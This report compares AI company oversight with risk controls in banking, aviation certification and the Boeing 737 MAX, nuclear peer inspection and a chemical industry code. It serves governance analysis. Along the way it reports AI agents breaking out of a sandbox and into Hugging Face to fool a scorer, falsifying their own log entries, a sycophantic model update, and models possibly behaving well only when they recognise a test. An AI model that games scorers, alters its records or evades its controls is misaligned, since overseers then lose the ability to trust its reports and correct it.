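Clawbacks make more sense for near misses, when the company survives and can establish who did what. For instance, a company could cancel the bonuses of managers who ran dangerous tests without the monitoring its own rules required. It would have to punish people for skipping the monitoring, not for reporting that a model had escaped, or staff would learn to hide escapes.

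### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can overrule that decision. Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not on the company's board.

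On paper, OpenAI's committee is more independent than most bank risk officers, who usually work for the chief executive. But its members are part-time directors who have to rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them what is wrong. Credit Suisse's chief risk officer worked full time and still heard about Archegos last. The committee's power to halt a release also would not have stopped the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

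Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which designed the Trust so that they could eventually choose most of the board. They normally have no role in approving releases, except when Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

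Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is much closer to a bank risk officer's. Under the 2024 version of its policy, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the Trust. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan's seniority would raise Anthropic's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, and he understands the models far better than Credit Suisse's former salesman understood risk. But Kaplan also leads the research, which gives him an obvious reason to want the models released.

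A board's formal powers can fail when the staff have a lot of money at stake. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86bn. Many probably also admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so money may not have been the deciding factor. Still, a committee that halted a very profitable release could face the same kind of revolt.

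Smaller interventions that happen automatically may be easier to sustain. Credit Suisse relied on staff to confront a valued client, and nobody did. If the required deposit had risen automatically with the risk, it would have stayed low only if someone had decided to waive the increase. OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts already works this way. A company could also automate release decisions, for example by holding back any model that two expert testers object to until someone outside the product team clears it. That rule might have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, if OpenAI had treated the comment "slightly off" as an objection.

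## Aircraft approval, accident investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have less control over their safety checks than banks, which can choose how much power to give their risk officers. No US airline may fly a new type of airliner until a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has approved the design. When an airliner crashes, investigators who work for neither the maker nor the FAA find out why. Pilots also report their own mistakes in confidence, so that others can learn from errors that did no harm. Flying became very safe under this system, but then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, for the same reason, and killed 346 people.

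### Approval, investigation and confidential reports

FAA guidance says that a failure which would destroy an airliner should happen less than once per billion flight hours. A manufacturer cannot show this through flight testing alone. By the rule of three, it would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years.

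Engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If a system misbehaves only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, that should happen once in

100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion hours,

which meets the standard. A system that relies on one sensor misbehaves once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. The FAA therefore does not accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Like the ratings of mortgage securities, the calculation is far too optimistic if the parts tend to fail together.

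The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), fully independent of other agencies since 1975, investigates crashes. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less to lose by cooperating.

Confidential reporting began after a crash that a warning could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a system for sharing reports of such near misses. NASA collects the reports and removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation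 if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

### The fall in deaths

Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines made more than 100 million flights without a crash that killed more than one person. That period begins just after a crash that killed 50 people and ends just before one that killed 67, so it understates the crash rate. Even counting both, there was fewer than one such crash per 50 million flights. A record this long is strong evidence that the risk is low, unlike the shuttle's 24 successful missions.

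Much of the improvement came in one decade. In the late 1990s the FAA and the industry formed a joint team to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years. The team studied past crashes, chose the changes likely to save the most lives, and reported that the risk had fallen by 83%.

Approval alone can't explain that fall, because the government had been approving aircraft designs since the 1920s. Investigation and reporting probably explain more of it, since they showed what needed fixing. But regulators often had to impose the fixes. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Investigators had found the problem and engineers had built the alarm, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them and the regulator. Better engines and flight simulators also saved lives.

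### How the 737 MAX won approval

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, placed a huge order with Airbus. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but decided instead to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Airlines could then move their 737 pilots to the new model with a short computer course. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

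The larger engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it back down. The president of a pilots' union later testified that MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel like the older 737 and so spare airlines the cost of training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement.

MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. According to a House Transportation Committee (2020) fact sheet, this broke an FAA requirement. Boeing had not classed a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct one, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds for this. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took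 more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he first heard of it in 2020.

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the approval work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do it all. By the end of the process, Boeing's staff were handling 87% of the MAX's certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's Inspector General. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did such work, 39% reported undue pressure. That year Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. The Inspector General found that Boeing had not submitted documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers responsible for the approval did not. OpenAI had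 a similar problem in 2026, when one team had seen the agents' message board but the leaders in charge had not.

The committee blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan (Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), but the Inspector General's findings support the central facts. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules. If it had, the rules were inadequate. NASA likewise followed procedure when it issued waivers for the O-rings, and that did not make the O-rings any safer.

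Airbus and Boeing both needed approval for their aircraft, so neither could gain by skipping it. In principle, this should have removed the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. But Boeing could still gain by designing an aircraft that needed less review, and by saying little about anything that might lead the FAA to require more.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. Like the crew that crashed in 1974, they had not heard about the earlier near miss. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing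 all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued a directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December (FlightGlobal). The analysis predicted 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The crash figure was 770 times the threshold of 0.02, above which the FAA must at least issue a directive. But the FAA had already issued one, and Boeing expected to fix the software in "maybe six weeks-ish", so the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

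This decision is easier to defend than it sounds. The forecast assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years (Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)). If each aircraft flies for 30 years, it amounts to one crash in about 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Roughly 350 were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash within six weeks was

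350 × (6/52) / 9,400 = 0.4%.

A typical crash in the forecast would have killed 190 people, so the expected number of deaths was less than one. Grounding every MAX for six weeks would have been expensive, and a careful regulator might have accepted that risk.

The FAA's worse mistake was its estimate that 99 of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds (AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019)). Only two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed while the other had recovered with the help of an extra pilot. If 1% of crews fail, the chance of a crash in two attempts is only 2%. The FAA could reply that neither crew had seen the directive. But if it had assumed that one crew in three would fail, the same method would have predicted about 500 crashes, and a 13% chance of one within six weeks.

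The fix was not ready in six weeks. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew cut power to the tail's trim motor, as the directive required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The United States grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had.

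Aerospace America reported that the head of the FAA later defended the decision, saying the agency had believed the directive was enough. The agency's top safety official told the committee "No, it did not" when asked whether the discoveries after the first crash had raised serious red flags. The FAA therefore seems to have neglected the risk rather than knowingly accepted it.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. They seem to have been protecting the promise of cheap training, and there is little sign that they expected a crash. The disaster cost Boeing about $20bn, so the company would have had a strong financial reason to prevent it if its managers had understood the danger.

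### The 2020 law and the door panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who work on the agency's behalf, and requires the agency to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots react.

The law also required an outside review of the method behind the 15.4 figure. The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. They recommended independent checks and asked the FAA to show how much a result depends on uncertain inputs. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with them. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who had done several such analyses, told The Columbian that the process takes something qualitative "and makes it look quantitative".

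On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

The panel blowout showed that Boeing had not become a careful company. It is not evidence that the new approval rules failed, because the fault was in manufacturing and the 2020 law dealt mainly with design. The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems, but the FAA did not finish that rule until April 2024. The FAA had become quicker to act. It grounded 171 aircraft the day after the blowout, whereas in 2018 it had left the MAX flying after 189 deaths. It also limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

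### What AI has and lacks

Aircraft approval works because regulators and engineers already know a lot about how aircraft fail. AI companies have only part of that knowledge.

| What aviation relies on | What AI has |
|---|---|
| Agreed tests with a pass mark | Many tests, but no agreed pass mark for catastrophic risk |
| Known failure rates for parts | Nothing comparable for the parts of a model |
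| Designs that change slowly over decades | New models every few months, often with new abilities |
| Long operating records | Billions of conversations, but on models that companies soon replace |
| Crashes that everyone can see | Some visible harm, but also break-ins that neither side noticed at the time |
| Flight recorders | Very detailed logs, which agents have tried to alter |

Detailed logs are AI's main advantage over aviation in investigating accidents. A flight recorder stores a few hundred measurements and the sound in the cockpit, while an AI company can keep every step an agent took and much of its written reasoning. But outside investigators who examined transcripts after OpenAI's July 2026 incident found that agents had deliberately falsified some entries in more than 7% of them. The falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

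A regulator could still require a company to argue that a model is safe before releasing it. The regulator would probably depend on the company's own staff even more than the FAA depended on Boeing's, because few outsiders know how to test the newest models. Approval before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack. Aviation rules apply earlier, and a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to test-fly a prototype.

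### Legal duties in California and Europe

Neither the United States nor the European Union has such an approval for frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 delegates more than the FAA did, because AI companies write their own standards, whereas Boeing's employees checked the MAX against the government's. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, which would hardly matter to a company that expected to gain $0.6bn from a release.

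Developers must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside this duty. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, were less certain that it did. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same way.

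Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before investigators reported that agents had tried to falsify their own records. This finding slightly strengthens the case for deception, although the agents' behaviour was mostly meant to fool an automated scorer and seldom seemed aimed at deceiving people. A regulator shouldn't have to settle such questions before it learns of an incident. The 1974 warning would have been useless if United had needed to prove a materially higher risk of catastrophe before sending it.

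The EU's AI Act requires more. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less clear how far it covers models that companies use only internally.

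### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the July incident depended on OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how far the break-in spread, or whether the company's planned fixes would work.

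OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. This could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the team spoke to nine researchers in some depth and read about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps. It could not run the model responsible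 for about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had shut that model down, and its remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

The team also had too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called this "laughably unacceptable" if models are really scheming together. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

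The team still learned that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had worked out how to generate those answers within hours (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also let the team return twice when its first set of data proved incomplete. A company determined to hide something would probably have stopped at the two days it first offered.

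But OpenAI could have stopped there. The researchers say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing the report, though they stand by its conclusions. NTSB investigators don't need a company's invitation to investigate a crash. They spent about 17 months investigating the door panel, and could examine Boeing's factory and the FAA's oversight of it as well as the aircraft.

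### Proposals for an AI crash investigator

In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the concern that OpenAI had limited the audit. State attorneys general (2026) had already told the company that it may have broken state and federal law. They can investigate, but because their job is to find out whether OpenAI broke the law, its staff have a reason to say as little as possible.

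Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). Investigations would begin only when clearly defined triggers were met, and the law would protect some confidential information. The Aspen Institute has proposed a process for states to investigate AI incidents (Fox-Sowell, in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*). Members of Congress have proposed independent security audits and a power to shut models down (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026)).

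An investigator would help most if another body could act on its findings. The FAA knew within days that MCAS was involved in the first MAX crash, but the aircraft kept flying because the agency trusted its estimate of how pilots would respond. The NTSB could only have recommended a grounding, not ordered one. If no regulator could act on an AI investigator's findings, the investigator would have to rely on the company to stop, as OpenAI did in July and September.

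Confidential reporting would be cheaper and could begin sooner. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones from staff and the public. In aviation, confidential reports go to an agency that removes the reporter's name and cannot punish anyone. After OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers in October, an engineer there who sees an agent on the internet might find it easier to report this to a similar agency.

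## Peer inspection in nuclear power and voluntary codes in chemicals

Companies can also inspect one another. American nuclear operators have done so since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their plants have become far more reliable. In 1989 chemical companies adopted a shared code that had no inspectors and no real penalties, and the firms that signed up seem to have cut pollution no faster than other firms.

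### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The operators of America's nuclear plants set up INPO later that year. They pay its budget of about $110m and lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, according to the chapter INPO wrote for the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

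A team of 18 to 25 experts inspects each plant, and a smaller team visits about two years later. The inspectors examine maintenance, engineering and management, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO rates the plant overall from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the results to the operator's chief executive. Between visits, a plant's staff can compare each of its reactors with the rest of the industry on the same indicators, according to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

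INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with other operators' chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's latest ratings, by name. A chief executive with a poorly rated plant had to sit through this among peers who knew what the rating meant.

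A bad report can also cost an operator money. INPO sends its evaluations to the operators' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves and checks the reports for problems that could affect whether it will insure a member. Insurers also refer to INPO's standards when they set premiums, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company has not reported. The NRC can shut a plant down, and in 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years and got little more than promises. Early in 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company's directors,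 and its two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

### Why operators put up with it

Rees's explanation is in his book's title, *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators believed that one more serious accident could turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant, so each had a stake in how well the others were run.

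Suppose there are 100 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, and any accident closes them all. The owner of one plant has a 0.1% chance of losing it through the owner's own mistakes. The chance of losing it through somebody else's is

1 − 0.999⁹⁹ = 9.4%.

The owner therefore has a strong reason to pay for inspections of the other 99 plants. But an owner who cuts corners bears only a hundredth of the industry's loss if their plant has an accident, so each owner is also tempted to leave the effort to the others. Fear of a shared disaster can persuade companies to set up an inspectorate, but the inspectorate still needs some way to discipline them.

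Newcomers may not feel the same fear, because they have no existing plants to lose if somebody else has an accident. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Others said they might join, or that it was too early to decide.

### Thirty years of better numbers

By the industry's own count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by 2000. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s.

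No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, the chance of a meltdown is therefore below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. With some 94 reactors running, one meltdown every 16 years would still be consistent with the record. The record is better evidence that the risk has fallen than that it is low. American reactors had run for only about 450 reactor-years by the time of the accident in March 1979. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance that the only meltdown would come so early is 450/4,950, or 1 in 11, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

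It is very hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after the same accident and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. A 1998 MIT study, which Camacho describes, credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more output, but its estimate came from a model.

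The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, gives INPO much of the credit and told Camacho that its reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. If operators listen to INPO largely because the NRC backs it, fewer inspections could weaken INPO's influence as well as federal oversight.

### Plants sold to competitive owners

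About half of America's reactors changed owners when states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000. The old owners were utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept the profit, so many people feared they would skimp on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the plants that were sold with how it changed at those that were not, and attributed the difference to the sales. Safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer malfunctions that forced a change in power, and their workers received less radiation. The plants also produced substantially more electricity.

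In a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were careful because shutdowns were expensive. An idle plant earns nothing, and INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10m. Competition can therefore encourage safety when unsafe companies quickly lose money.

The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small problems are less likely to have a large one. Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Profit alone, Hausman says, would not make owners careful enough, because their liability for a catastrophe is limited. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of plants, so the study cannot show what either organisation contributed.

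### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery had been about 0.6%.

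The corrosion had taken years. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and were replacing rust-clogged air filters far more often than normal. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors had recognised the corrosion, and the NRC's published safety indicators for the plant were good. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses small, countable events to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as Hausman had to.

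The NRC had wanted plants of this type inspected for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general found that it did so largely to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the cost of an earlier shutdown. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about past inspections. The employees probably did not know about the hole, since it kept the plant closed for two years and cost the company far more than an early inspection would have. So the strong financial incentive that Hausman describes existed but failed because the people responding to it had misjudged the risk.

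In 2003 INPO began special visits to check for this kind of leakage and corrosion, which it knew to look for only because workers had found the hole in time.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

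In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code worked, using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

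Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms sped up. The difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. So there is good reason to doubt that the code helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

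Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured routine pollution, not the chance of another Bhopal. King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to be much use in judging a firm's performance.

The code had more than 100 recommended practices but few measurable targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

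A code like this may attract the wrong members, because dirty companies gain the most from looking like clean ones. After joining, they have little reason to spend money on improvements that nobody will check. The association later introduced a security programme with outside verification (the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has said that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

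### Which conditions AI meets

King and Lenox compared their results with Rees's account of INPO and suggested that self-regulation needs penalties applied by well-informed outsiders. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also thought it helped that nuclear operators were few and hardly competed. The lack of competition seems less important now, since operators kept sharing safety information after many of them began to compete.

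| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Mostly through reputation | Unclear |
| People from outside the firm check its work | Yes | No | At a few companies, by invitation |
| Inspectors have an agreed standard | Yes, with a rating from 1 to 5 | Practices, but few targets | No |
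| Poor performers pay a price | Embarrassment, insurance costs, possible closure | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| A regulator can step in | Yes | Yes, but the code did not depend on it | In the EU, but with few powers in the US |

An accident at one AI company does less harm to its rivals than an accident at one nuclear operator does to other operators. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no government stopped the work of OpenAI's rivals, and customers who lost faith in OpenAI could switch to one of them. A much worse accident might lead governments to restrict the whole industry, but a company that thinks such an accident very unlikely will not police its rivals to avoid those restrictions.

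The AI industry's own safety body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes guidance and funds research, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. That is a useful part of what INPO does, but the Forum does not inspect or rank its members.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic was one signatory, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the others. The accord calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but it is only "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald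 Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Unless it does, a company that hires a weak auditor can claim to comply just as a careful company can, which was also the problem with Responsible Care.

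### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which had helped investigate the July attack. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

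The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to alarms, which an outsider cannot learn by testing the model. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument. But it is right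 about the July attack, because the model mostly responsible was never meant for release.

Six people working full time at one company may well see more of it than INPO's visiting teams see of a plant. But INPO's inspectors have decades of experience of what a well-run plant looks like, and nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI companies.

### What METR found and what it could not see

Before METR had people inside Anthropic, it was already reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR then published a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic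 to make to the report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to improve its argument, though this does not necessarily make its models safer.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026)). On 20 October METR published a review of the part on misalignment. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

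METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have learned this from the published report, which is the best argument for giving outsiders access to private information.

But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. More access cannot fully solve this. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, even a reviewer who reads every test result will see only good behaviour. METR was in a similar position to the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who had full access to the plant and saw good indicators.

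Readers also have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the job. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that some evaluators also share investors and funders with the wider AI research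 community, which adds to the distrust.

METR has responded mainly by disclosing its ties and publishing its findings, and it took no payment for the July inquiry. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

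METR's reviews are the best evidence in its favour, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. But friendship may affect judgement less visibly, for example by making an evaluator slower to suspect that someone is hiding something.

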